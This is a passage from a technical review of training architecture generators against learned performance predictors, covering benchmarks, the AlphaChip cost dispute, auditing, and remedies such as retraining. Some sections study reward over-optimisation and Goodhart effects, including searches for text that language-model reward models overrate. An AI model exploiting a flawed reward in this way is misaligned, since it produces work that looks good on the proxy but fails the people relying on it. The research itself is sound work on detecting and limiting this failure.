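White and colleagues also used 16 of the predictors to guide evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation, which chooses what to measure next partly by how uncertain the predictions are. Predictors with a higher tau tended to lead to better searches. This is good evidence for choosing a predictor by tau when it guides another search method. It is weaker evidence about training on predictions alone, because both methods fully evaluated 20 new networks in every round and updated the predictor with the results.

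Adding early training losses and a score from the untrained network to a learned predictor's inputs also raised tau by up to 30% over the next-best method. The early losses require partially training each design, so a reward that has to score millions of designs could add only the untrained-network score.

### NAS-Bench-301

Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, built predictors to let researchers test search methods without training any networks. Their benchmark for the DARTS space, usually called NAS-Bench-301, uses about 60,000 measured networks, most of which came from running ten search methods, including random search.

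They tested the three best kinds of predictor in several ways. To see how well the predictors captured noise, they trained 500 networks five times each and compared the spread of the results with the spread of predictions from an ensemble of ten predictors. The last column gives the KL divergence between the two, where lower is better.

| Predictor | R-squared | Sparse tau | Mismatch in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
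| LGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.892 | 0.816 | 68.9 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.832 | 0.817 | 134.4 |
| Graph network | 0.832 | 0.778 | 16.4 |

LGBoost has the best R-squared, the two tree methods rank architectures equally well, and the graph network models noise best. But even the graph network seems overconfident. The result of a single training run differed from the mean of the other four by 0.138 points on average. If the noise is normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 points between runs, while the ensemble's standard deviation was only 0.06 for the graph network and 0.03 for the trees.

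This test also covers only the noise between repeated trainings of a network. For a reward, uncertainty about the predictor's error on unfamiliar designs matters more, and a predictor could handle one kind of uncertainty well and the other badly.

Zela and colleagues then compared searches on predicted scores with searches on true ones. They ran each search method five times on the predictors but only once on true scores, because a single real run took 115 GPU-days. The methods finished in about the same order, and the two that improved most sharply, an evolutionary search and a predictor-guided one, did so at about the same time as in the real runs. These results generally held when the predictors were trained without any data from the method being tested.

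The benchmark also corrected an earlier finding. Local search, which repeatedly moves from its current design to a better neighbour, had seemed to perform poorly on DARTS after 11.8 GPU-days. Longer runs on the predictors suggested that it becomes one of the best methods with about ten times as much search, and a longer real run confirmed this.

Despite these impressive results, the predictors may still be unsafe as rewards. A search curve plotted from predicted scores can look like the real curve even if the predictor overrates the designs behind it. Zela and colleagues saw some overrating where the searches ended up. XGBoost slightly underestimated the error of the best DARTS networks, and a second benchmark, on the FBNet space, slightly overestimated accuracy. When they trained the DARTS predictors only on random networks, the search curves stayed realistic, but predictions for the best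 networks got worse.

They also warn that people could design search methods that overfit the benchmark, and advise against testing a method only on a benchmark that uses the same kind of model as the method. Training a generator on a predictor's score directly pushes the generator to overfit the predictor.

### What later benchmarks changed

The first change was wider coverage. *Neural Architecture Search as Multiobjective Optimization Benchmarks* (2022) lists further benchmarks for layer sizes, hardware performance, language and speech.

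*Accel-NASBench* (2024) made the comparison of search runs more relevant to policy gradients by including REINFORCE, alongside evolutionary search and random search, on the MnasNet space. The true and predicted curves looked similar, and random search was clearly behind the other two methods in both. On DARTS, random search had come close to the best results, which makes that space a fairly easy test. As in NAS-Bench-301, each method had only one true run, against five predicted ones. Of these benchmark results, this one is closest to using a predictor as a policy-gradient reward, but similar curves leave the same doubt about whether the final designs are as good as predicted.

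Later work has also paid more attention to the top of the ranking. Ji and colleagues found that a predictor's top picks can improve greatly while tau hardly changes, so a high tau is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2021, at least for a search that needs an excellent design.

### Auditing a predictor during training

The most direct check is to measure some of the designs that the generator is proposing now:

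1. Draw a random sample of designs from the current generator.
2. Record each design's predicted score.
3. Measure each one in full.
4. Subtract the true score from the predicted score and average the differences.

Suppose an audit of 30 designs gives a mean gap of 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error is 2/√30, or 0.37. For 30 designs, a 95% interval extends about 2.05 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.8 to 2.2 points. The predictor is almost certainly overrating the generator's designs.

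Whether a gap of 1.5 points is a problem depends on how it has changed, because a constant bias doesn't affect a plain policy gradient. Researchers should therefore run the same audit before training starts. The change in the average true score is then

change in average predicted score − change in mean gap

If the first audit also covered 30 designs with a standard deviation of 2, and found a gap of 0.2 points, the gap has grown by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.3. If the average predicted score has risen by 5 points over the same period, the designs have improved by about 3.7 points, and training is working. If it has risen by only 1 point, the best estimate is that the designs have got 0.3 points worse, with an interval from 1.3 points worse to 0.7 better. In that case, the audit provides no good reason to keep training on this predictor without refitting it first.

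The average predicted scores in this calculation should come from thousands of designs. Otherwise, luck in the choice of 30 designs adds to the uncertainty.

The sample has to be random, because choosing the designs with the highest predicted scores would in itself make the gap between predicted and measured scores look larger. The predictor must not have trained on the sampled designs, since that would make the gap look too small. A design that fails to build should get the score the search assigns to failures, because leaving such designs out would hide some of the worst mistakes.

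The mean gap can be near zero even when the predictor's errors differ between designs. If it overrates deep networks by 2 points and underrates shallow ones by 2, the mean gap over an even mix is zero. Comparing the mean gaps for different kinds of design is therefore worthwhile, even though a small audit includes very few designs of each kind.

The same 30 designs also give a rough rank correlation. A predictor that ranks designs at random will get a tau between about −0.25 and 0.25 in 95% of audits of this size. The sample is large enough to detect a fall in tau from 0.6 to zero, but not one from 0.5 to 0.4.

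Halving the width of the interval for the mean gap takes four times as many designs. The budget of *v* = 200 measurements in the first section's examples would be enough for six audits of 30 designs each. One should come before training and one at the end, which leaves four for the stages in between.

### When the measured score is only a stand-in

This audit compares the predictor with the measured score, but the measured score may not be the real goal. A search might measure accuracy after short training or performance in a simulator, when people actually want a good classifier or a good chip. If all three quantities use the same units, the total error has two parts:

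predicted score − real goal = (predicted score − measured score) + (measured score − real goal)

The second gap can be large even when an audit shows that the first is zero. To detect the second gap, researchers need a separate audit in which they evaluate a few designs on the real goal.

*ArchGym* (Krishnan, Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) is an example in which the first gap can be small. The team built a common interface between search algorithms and hardware simulators, and used the logged results to train random forests that replace a simulator of memory controllers, the circuits that manage a computer's main memory. The forests predict latency, power and energy, and run about 2,000 times faster than the simulator.

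The abstract gives a typical error of 0.61%, but the table of results lists 0.61, with no unit, for a power predictor trained on data from one search algorithm. With data from four algorithms, the power error fell to 0.00191, the energy error from 0.4 to 0.00028, and the latency error from 0.567 to 0.0415. Varied data evidently helped a great deal, but without units, readers can't compare these errors with the differences between good designs.

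The speed-up is especially attractive for reinforcement learning, which did poorly in Krishnan and colleagues' own searches on real simulators with up to 10,000 simulated designs and improved drastically with 100,000 or more. They suggest using the forests to provide that many evaluations. But none of the four algorithms that produced the varied data was reinforcement learning, and Krishnan and colleagues warn that such models can have large errors on unfamiliar designs. The forests are promising candidates for a policy-gradient reward but still need to be tested as one. Even a forest that matched the simulator exactly would differ from real hardware wherever the simulator does.

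### The dispute over Google's chip placement

Google's chip-placement work shows the second gap by itself. The method, now called AlphaChip, trains a policy to decide where a chip's *macros* go. These are large ready-made blocks, mostly memories. The policy places them one at a time, a separate program arranges groups of the smaller cells around them, and a hand-written formula scores the result. With the weights used in the tests below, the cost is

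wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

where each term is a rough estimate made before the detailed layout, and the reward is minus the cost. The reward is a formula and not a learned predictor, so there is no prediction error. Any mismatch with the finished chip comes from the formula.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) measured that mismatch in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, whose expanded version passed peer review in December 2025. They used commercial software to complete the layouts for 30 placements of one processor design, Ariane, that had low proxy costs, then computed Kendall's tau between the proxy cost and the final results.

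| Final result | Tau with cost |
|---|---|
| Total wire length | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.32 |
| Area | 0.06 |
| Total timing shortfall | 0.09 |
| Worst timing shortfall | 0.05 |

The timing shortfall is how far signals miss the deadline set by the chip's clock. With 30 placements, the values for wire length and power are too high to be plausibly due to chance, while the other three are indistinguishable from zero. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the formula isn't a sound target for optimisation.

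The timing result is less settled than this suggests. Cheng and colleagues also list nine runs of one method on the same design. Ranking those runs by cost and by total timing shortfall gives a tau of 0.72, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten runs of simulated annealing, a classic method that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer bad ones, give 0.29. The link between cost and timing seems to depend heavily on which placements are compared.

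Comparing placement methods gives the clearest reason to distrust the formula. These are Cheng and colleagues' results for BlackParrot, a larger processor, in a 45-nanometre manufacturing process. Lower is better in every column.

| Source of the placement | Cost | Wire length | Power | Total timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 1,487 ns |
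| Commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 356 ns |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 4.82 W | 1,203 ns |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 4.49 W | 868 ns |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 322 ns |

The human placement has the worst cost but the best timing, and the annealed placement has the best cost but the worst timing. The mismatch is smaller in some of the other eight combinations of design and process. But on the two larger designs, human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on final results in five of six cases, despite higher costs.

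*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) is Google's reply to the first version of the study. It objects that Cheng and colleagues didn't pre-train the policy on other chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early and tested on outdated manufacturing processes. It also calls the correlation study flawed.

The expanded version addresses most of these points. Google had by then released a pre-trained policy, announced in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Cheng and colleagues started from this policy, used about ten times as many collection processes as before, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. Simulated annealing still reached a lower cost than the pre-trained policy in six of the nine cases. Some differences from Google's setup remain. For example,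 Cheng and colleagues used half as many collection processes as Google, which they argue only slows training.

Most of the objections concern how well Cheng and colleagues trained the policy, which affects how low a proxy cost it can reach but not whether a low proxy cost leads to a good chip. The objection about manufacturing processes is relevant to that second question, because Goldie and colleagues say that the density and congestion terms may need adjusting for older processes. However, the 30 placements in the expanded study use a 7-nanometre process, though an academic one and not Google's own. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) also supports the criticism. It ran six AI placement methods through the full design process and found that early estimates of this kind correlate only weakly with final quality.

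Neither side is neutral, since Goldie and Mirhoseini developed AlphaChip and Kahng is an author of RePlAce. Cheng and colleagues have published their data and scripts, which makes their results easier to check. Google's strongest evidence is that it used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of its TPU chips. Goldie and colleagues also report that AlphaChip clearly beat two commercial programs in a blind internal test in 2020, but the vendors' licences forbid publishing such comparisons. These successes could have happened even if the cost formula ranks good layouts poorly, because engineers can run promising layouts through the full design process and keep only those that do well.

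## Why does training against a predictor go wrong?

A predictor that is right about nearly every design can still mislead a generator, even when the measured score is exactly what people want. Training on predictions favours designs that the predictor overrates, so their measured scores fall short of the predictions, though the designs usually still improve. Training can also move the generator into parts of the design space where the predictor is badly wrong, and then the designs can get worse the longer training goes on. The two problems need separate treatment because the predicted score rises in both cases and so can't be used to tell them apart.

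### Picking lucky errors

Suppose the true scores in a design space have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the predictor adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point to each. If both follow a normal distribution, the predicted scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or 2.236 points. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest predicted score among 1,000 random designs is on average 7.2 points above the mean.

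Its true score is lower. True differences account for four fifths of the variance in predicted scores and errors for one fifth, and the winner's lead divides in the same proportion:

expected true score = 7.2 × 4/(4 + 1) = 5.8

The other 1.4 points are luck. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates, with all scores measured from the mean.

| Candidates | Predicted score of the pick | True score of the pick | True score of the best candidate |
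|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |

As the search covers more candidates, the gap between the selected candidate's predicted and true scores grows, but its true score also rises. Reporting the predicted score would therefore exaggerate the result, even though searching more candidates still finds better ones.

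When the candidates differ by much less than the predictor's typical error, most of the winner's lead in predicted score comes from chance errors in the predictions. The search then makes almost no progress, but it doesn't go backwards.

A generator trained against a fixed predictor gradually comes to favor designs that the predictor overrates. The predictor gives a design the same score every time, so if that score is too high, training keeps making the design more likely. Real measurements have a new error each time, so their noise averages out when the generator proposes the same design repeatedly.

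*Guided Evolution with Binary Discriminators for ML Program Search* (2024) tested how random mistakes affect an evolutionary search of NAS-Bench-101. It used a comparator that always picked the better of two networks, then flipped its choices at random with a fixed probability. The search converged fastest with no flips and slowest when only 60% of the choices were right. Random mistakes like these slow a search down, but they don't steer it toward any particular kind of bad design.

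### Moving to where the predictor is wrong

Real predictors often make the same mistake about a whole family of designs. Suppose that among the measured networks, the deeper ones were always better. A predictor may then give its highest scores to extremely deep networks, although these fail to train. Take a generator that starts with three groups of designs:

| Group | Starting share | Predicted score | True score |
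|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.099 | 4 | 4 |
| Overrated | 0.001 | 8 | −5 |

The predictor is exactly right about 99.9% of the designs, and its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with the true scores. A random sample of 200 designs has only an 18% chance of including an overrated one.

We can represent training by multiplying each group's share by exp(*b* × predicted score), then rescaling the shares to sum to 1. Here *b* represents how strongly training favors higher predicted scores. For any given KL divergence from the starting shares, this weighting gives the highest mean predicted score.

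| *b* | Share of good designs | Share of overrated designs | KL divergence | Mean predicted score | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.47 | 1.99 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 2.67 | 4.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.968 | 6.62 | 7.87 | −4.71 |

Training improves the generator at first. By *b* = 0.5 the overrated designs are 32 times more common, but they are still rare, and the gain in good designs matters far more. The true score peaks at about 1.85 when *b* is near 0.7. After that the overrated designs dominate, and by *b* = 2 the generator is much worse than when it started. The predicted score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

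Plain REINFORCE would end with the same result, but more slowly, because its updates are proportional to each option's current probability. If we treat each group as a single option, the starting update is 0.36 for the good group and 0.008 for the overrated one. The generator would therefore shift toward the good designs first, and the true score could stay high for a long time before it collapsed. A few good measurements midway through training wouldn't prove that further training was safe.

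Because predictions take little compute, a search can score more designs and so find rare mistakes more easily. At the starting shares, a search that scores 12,800 designs finds about 13 overrated ones. If it measures them, their low true scores steer the generator away from them. A search that scores ten million designs with the predictor finds about 10,000, and all of them receive a high reward.

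Such mistakes are most likely among designs unlike the measured ones. Liu and colleagues' predictors lost much of their rank correlation on cells only one block larger than those in their training data. *A Novel Training Protocol for Performance Predictors of Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) points to a related problem. A search tries to find designs better than any measured so far, but a predictor that interpolates between measured scores can't accurately predict scores outside their range. A random forest, for example, averages measured scores, so it can't predict a score higher than the best one measured. If a predictor gives all the excellent designs about the same score, training doesn't push the generator toward the best of them, and the true score levels off instead of falling.

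### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

The best measurements of over-optimisation come from research on language models, not architecture search. Developers often train chat models against a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

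Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, in place of human judges because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for checking. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The proxy corresponds to a performance predictor, and the gold score to the true score.

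They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* selection has the model write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning used PPO, with no penalty on KL divergence in the main runs. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

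The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when *d* = 2 (about 150 answers) and returns to zero when *d* = 4 (about 24 million answers). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 when *d* is about 4.5 and returns to zero when *d* is about 12.2. These values of α and β are only illustrations, but best-of-n always loses its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times.

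The best-of-n curve is better supported than the reinforcement-learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve fit better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues use both of the problems described above to explain their results. Selecting for independent errors makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which lowers α. But if those errors are normally distributed, as in the example with 1,000 candidates, the gold score should never fall. They therefore attribute most of the decline, and so most of β, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately.

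Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe KL distance for one method can't be carried over to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

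None of the fitted constants apply to architectures, and the range of distances is different too. A generator that starts with equal probabilities for the 423,000 networks in NAS-Bench-101 has a KL divergence of 13 when it has settled on a single network, so *d* can't exceed 3.6. In a small space, the generator may run out of designs before the curve turns down. The gold and proxy models were also both GPT-3 models, so they may have shared mistakes that a performance predictor and a real system would not share.

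### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems to be general, though the exact formula is less certain.

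That work also found that models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as answer length. A small performance predictor could easily extrapolate from depth or parameter count in the same way.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the highest reachable gain depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the peak gold score.

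The peak rose very slowly, roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. With 500 times more data, √(log *M*) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, trained on labels without noise, this formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

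The result also held when best-of-n was replaced with the exponential weights from the three-group example, applied to a fixed pool of answers. These tests involved no policy training, so they don't cover what happens when a generator learns from its own samples.

Their theory explains why data would limit the gain. In their model, every answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. They prove that

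gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *p* is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given question. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and reveal nothing about any others. The most a search can do with this information is to find the best relevant answer among those 2*M*.

The limit from *K* also applies to the earlier example. For the best of 1,000 designs, *K* is 5.9 and σ is 2, so the gain can't exceed 6.9, and the expected gain was 5.8. The limit from *M* applies less directly to architectures. A performance predictor is useful because similar designs tend to have similar scores, but in Aouad and colleagues' model all the scores are independent.

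### Heavy-tailed errors

The 1,000-candidate example assumed bell-shaped errors, which are very rarely extreme. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential as the values get larger. The design with the highest predicted score is then probably one with a single enormous error rather than a good design with a small error in its favor.

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect depends heavily on how the measure's errors are distributed. The paper models the measure as the true score plus an independent error, and examines how the measure and the true score correlate among the top-scoring options. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation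 shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true scores, the correlation can become negative, so that selecting for still higher measured scores does harm.

For power-law errors, they suggest a rule of thumb that keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation, can be counterproductive. By this rule, keeping only the top 14% requires a correlation of 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% requires 0.99995. With the best R-squared in Zela and colleagues' tests on the DARTS space, 0.892, you would keep about the top third. But the rule may not apply there, because Zela and colleagues didn't find power-law errors in their predictors.

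Limiting the KL divergence doesn't necessarily help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose one design in a billion has a predicted score of a million. A generator that proposes it once in 10,000 attempts raises its average predicted score by 100 with a KL divergence of only about 0.001, even if its other designs don't improve.

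They then tested whether two open reward models for language have heavy tails. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling, the larger of the two models, would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model would almost never have written it. Using this text in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13, so it is useless as an exploit. A more powerful search might find a more effective one.

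Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true score shouldn't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably happened because the errors depend on the true score. They give an example in which the predictor is perfect for very good and very bad options but has large, bell-shaped errors for ordinary ones. Its errors average zero at every level of true score, yet the options with the highest predictions are nearly all ordinary.

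*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true scores. In one of its cases, large errors coincide with low true scores, and the true score then falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so a light tail does not guarantee safety.

For architecture predictors, this dependence is probably the greater danger. An error of a million is impossible when the score is an accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, or when the predictor is a random forest, which can't predict a score above the highest in its training data. (Scores from a ranking loss have no such ceiling.) But in the three-group example, overrating one group by only 13 points was enough to ruin the generator, because the errors all fell on the worst designs.

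### The nearest evidence from architecture search

Several architecture searches have used policy gradients to train a generator on rewards measured under tight limits. These rewards weren't learned, but like predictions, they are imperfect substitutes for a full evaluation.

*Scalable Reinforcement-Learning-Based Neural Architecture Search for Cancer Deep Learning Research* (Balaprakash, Wild and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to design networks that predict how tumour cells respond to pairs of drugs. Many copies of the generator, called agents, ran at once on a supercomputer. Each proposed network trained for one pass through a tenth of the data, for at most ten minutes, and its R-squared on separate data was the reward.

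They then increased the share of the data to 20%, 30% and 40%. More data should make the reward a better guide to a network's final performance, but it also slows training. At 40%, many networks couldn't finish training in ten minutes, and rewards didn't rise above zero until 80 minutes into the search. By 160 minutes, they had caught up with the rewards in the other runs. The agents had learned to favour small networks that train fast, since only these could finish in time.

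The time limit had become part of what the agents were optimising. Balaprakash and colleagues don't report a resulting loss of accuracy, so it is unknown whether this did any damage. Small networks were also desirable in this study. The best one for the drug task had 1.9 million weights and an R-squared of 0.93, compared with 13.8 million weights and 0.926 for the hand-designed network. A predictor fitted to time-limited measurements would also favour networks that train quickly, and an audit that used the same time limit would not detect this bias.

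In the study's task of separating tumours from normal tissue, two agents could get rewards of 1.0 and 0.4 for the same architecture because of different random starting weights. Each agent stored its rewards and reused them if it proposed the same architecture again, so a lucky 1.0 would persist, like a fixed error in a predictor.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural Architecture Refinement* that short training favours shallow networks with many skip connections, which carry data past one or more layers. Such networks learn quickly at first, even if others would overtake them later. Jiang and colleagues compared a network that a policy-gradient search had found for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a hand-designed network with a similar number of layers. The searched network was more accurate on CIFAR-10 (95.4% against 94.2%) but 0.5 to 2 points worse on three face-recognition tests.

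They call this architecture overfitting. The result is consistent with their argument about short training but doesn't confirm it, because it compares only two networks, and a network can do badly on faces even if its CIFAR-10 reward was perfectly accurate.

*Learning to reinforcement learn for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) compares short and long training more directly. The architecture that scored best with early-stopped training during the search wasn't the best after longer training. This could happen because the search picked an architecture whose early score was too high by chance, or because early stopping favours architectures that learn quickly. None of these three studies shows the true score falling as the generator trains for longer.

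### A surrogate that stopped helping

*Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (Plotzki and Peitz, 2026) comes closer to the problem of movement, although it deals with fluid control, not architectures. Plotzki and Peitz trained a policy to reduce convection, the circulation that carries heat upwards, by controlling 12 heaters under a layer of fluid. They measured success by the Nusselt number, which is 1 when there is no convection and was 4.00 when the heaters were left alone.

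Simulating the fluid in full is slow, so Plotzki and Peitz trained neural networks to predict its next state about 25 times faster. These surrogates replace only the simulator, and the reward is calculated from the state they predict. One surrogate was trained on simulations in which the heaters changed at random, and the other on simulations controlled by a policy that was being trained on that surrogate. Plotzki and Peitz trained policies with PPO on each surrogate and tested them in the full simulator.

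| Where the policy trained | Training steps | Nusselt number in the full simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted to random actions | 200,000 | 3.31 |
| Surrogate fitted to policy data | 600,000 | 2.97 |
| Full simulator | 400,000 | 2.74 |

The policy trained on the random-action surrogate improved quickly at first, but further training brought no more improvement in the full simulator. That policy achieved 55% of the reduction that training in the full simulator produced, while the policy trained on the other surrogate went on to achieve 82%.

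The fluid starts with four rotating cells, and good control merges them into two. Random heating almost never produces the two-cell state, so the surrogate fitted to random actions couldn't predict what would happen as its policy approached that state. The surrogate fitted to policy data was accurate for two cells but less accurate for the original four, so its policy learned more slowly at first and overtook the other only after about 350,000 steps.

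This is a clear case of distribution shift limiting a policy-gradient learner, though the true score plateaued rather than fell. A policy can't improve using a surrogate that fails to represent good states, but its true score falls only if the surrogate also rewards bad ones.

### The missing measurement

A direct test in architecture search would be to train a generator by policy gradient against a fixed predictor and plot the predicted and true scores as the generator moves away from its starting point. Such curves are hard to find in published work, at least for neural networks. *DCLP* (2023) has a suitable set-up, since one version of its search runs reinforcement learning on a fixed predictor and then returns the architecture with the best true performance. This is a sensible way to find a good network, but the best network can be excellent even if the generator's average proposal gets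 worse.

Chen and colleagues' comparator search and Song and colleagues' work on standard cells both found real improvements after training on learned rewards, but the designs may have been even better earlier in training.

Over-optimisation might explain the poor networks from some runs of Chen and colleagues' regression version, which used plain predicted accuracy as the reward. The generator may have moved to a kind of network whose accuracy the predictor overestimated. But the generator may instead have trained badly in those runs, and the final accuracies aren't enough to tell which happened.

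Researchers could easily test this on NAS-Bench-101, where they could look up the true score of each proposal at every stage and plot the whole curve without training any new networks.

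## How can over-optimisation be limited?

Researchers can limit over-optimisation by retraining the predictor, making it score unfamiliar designs conservatively, or combining it with other predictors. They can also restrain the generator by not training it on a weak predictor or by penalising movement away from its starting point. Nearly all the evidence comes from outside architecture search, and some comes from studies that trained no generator.

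### Retraining on the generator's own designs

The most direct remedy is to measure some of the designs the generator now proposes and refit the predictor to the results. In the convection-control study, the surrogate fitted to the policy's own data produced a better policy than the surrogate fitted to data from random actions.

Su, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Reward Modeling for Expensive-to-Evaluate Systems*, built an algorithm around this idea, called AdaReMo. Their three tasks were designing molecules that bind to a protein, choosing whom to isolate in an epidemic and laying out a city neighbourhood. A full evaluation took 8.6 to 15.2 seconds, far longer than the policy needed to propose a design. AdaReMo therefore runs the fast and slow parts side by side:

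1. The reward model goes through several rounds of fitting before the policy starts to learn, because its first scores are close to random.
2. The policy trains with PPO on the reward model's scores. Its latest proposals go into a memory pool of fixed size, which discards the oldest first.
3. Meanwhile, several processes take proposals from the memory pool, evaluate them in full and put the results in a second pool.
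4. Every few policy iterations, the algorithm fine-tunes the reward model on this second pool with a squared-error loss. The policy then continues with the updated model.

The reward can also include a quick, approximate evaluation:

reward = α × predicted score + (1 − α) × approximate score

In the epidemic task, for instance, the approximate score came from 3 simulations instead of 20. It corrects the worst predictions between updates.

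Su and colleagues saved the reward model after 100, 300 and 500 policy iterations and tested each version on molecules from the whole training run. The average error was under 0.8% for molecules from around the iteration at which that version was saved, and over 37.5% for molecules from outside that range. The lower figure probably understates the error, because the test molecules came from the pool used for fine-tuning and the model may have trained on some of them.

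The predictor's errors were large for both earlier and later designs, presumably because fine-tuning on recent data overwrites what it had learned before. A generator that drifted back towards older designs would then get inaccurate rewards. Refitting the predictor on all the measurements avoids this, and takes little time when there are only a few hundred.

How often the predictor is updated also matters. Su and colleagues tried intervals of one to nine iterations. When they updated it after every iteration, the policy still hadn't converged after 300 iterations, because too few new evaluations had finished to retrain the predictor properly. Waiting too long between updates lowered performance by 5.7%. This trade-off is worse when an evaluation takes hours. A search limited to a few hundred evaluations allows only a handful of updates, so the generator has to stop and wait for measurements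 or keep training on an outdated predictor.

On the molecule task, AdaReMo did slightly better than FREED, an earlier method that trains on real docking scores, which come from simulating how well a molecule binds. On three proteins, 31%, 42% and 48% of AdaReMo's molecules passed a reference score, compared with 25%, 35% and 41% of FREED's. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 10 percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain.

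The larger lead over MBPO, a standard method that trains a policy on a learned model of its environment, is weaker evidence than it seems. In one epidemic network, MBPO kept 27% of people healthy, while the three classic methods without reinforcement learning kept 30% to 33% healthy. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, also note that MBPO often does worse than the equivalent method with no learned model.

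Retraining the surrogate can only correct mistakes that appear among the measured designs. As the search policy trains, it proposes overrated designs more often, which makes these mistakes easier to find. In the three-group example, 50 measurements would have a 5% chance of including an overrated design at the start, but an 80% chance once such designs made up 3.2% of proposals. Retraining can't correct a bias in the measurements themselves, such as the time limit in Balaprakash and colleagues' search, which favoured small networks.

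### Updating without new measurements

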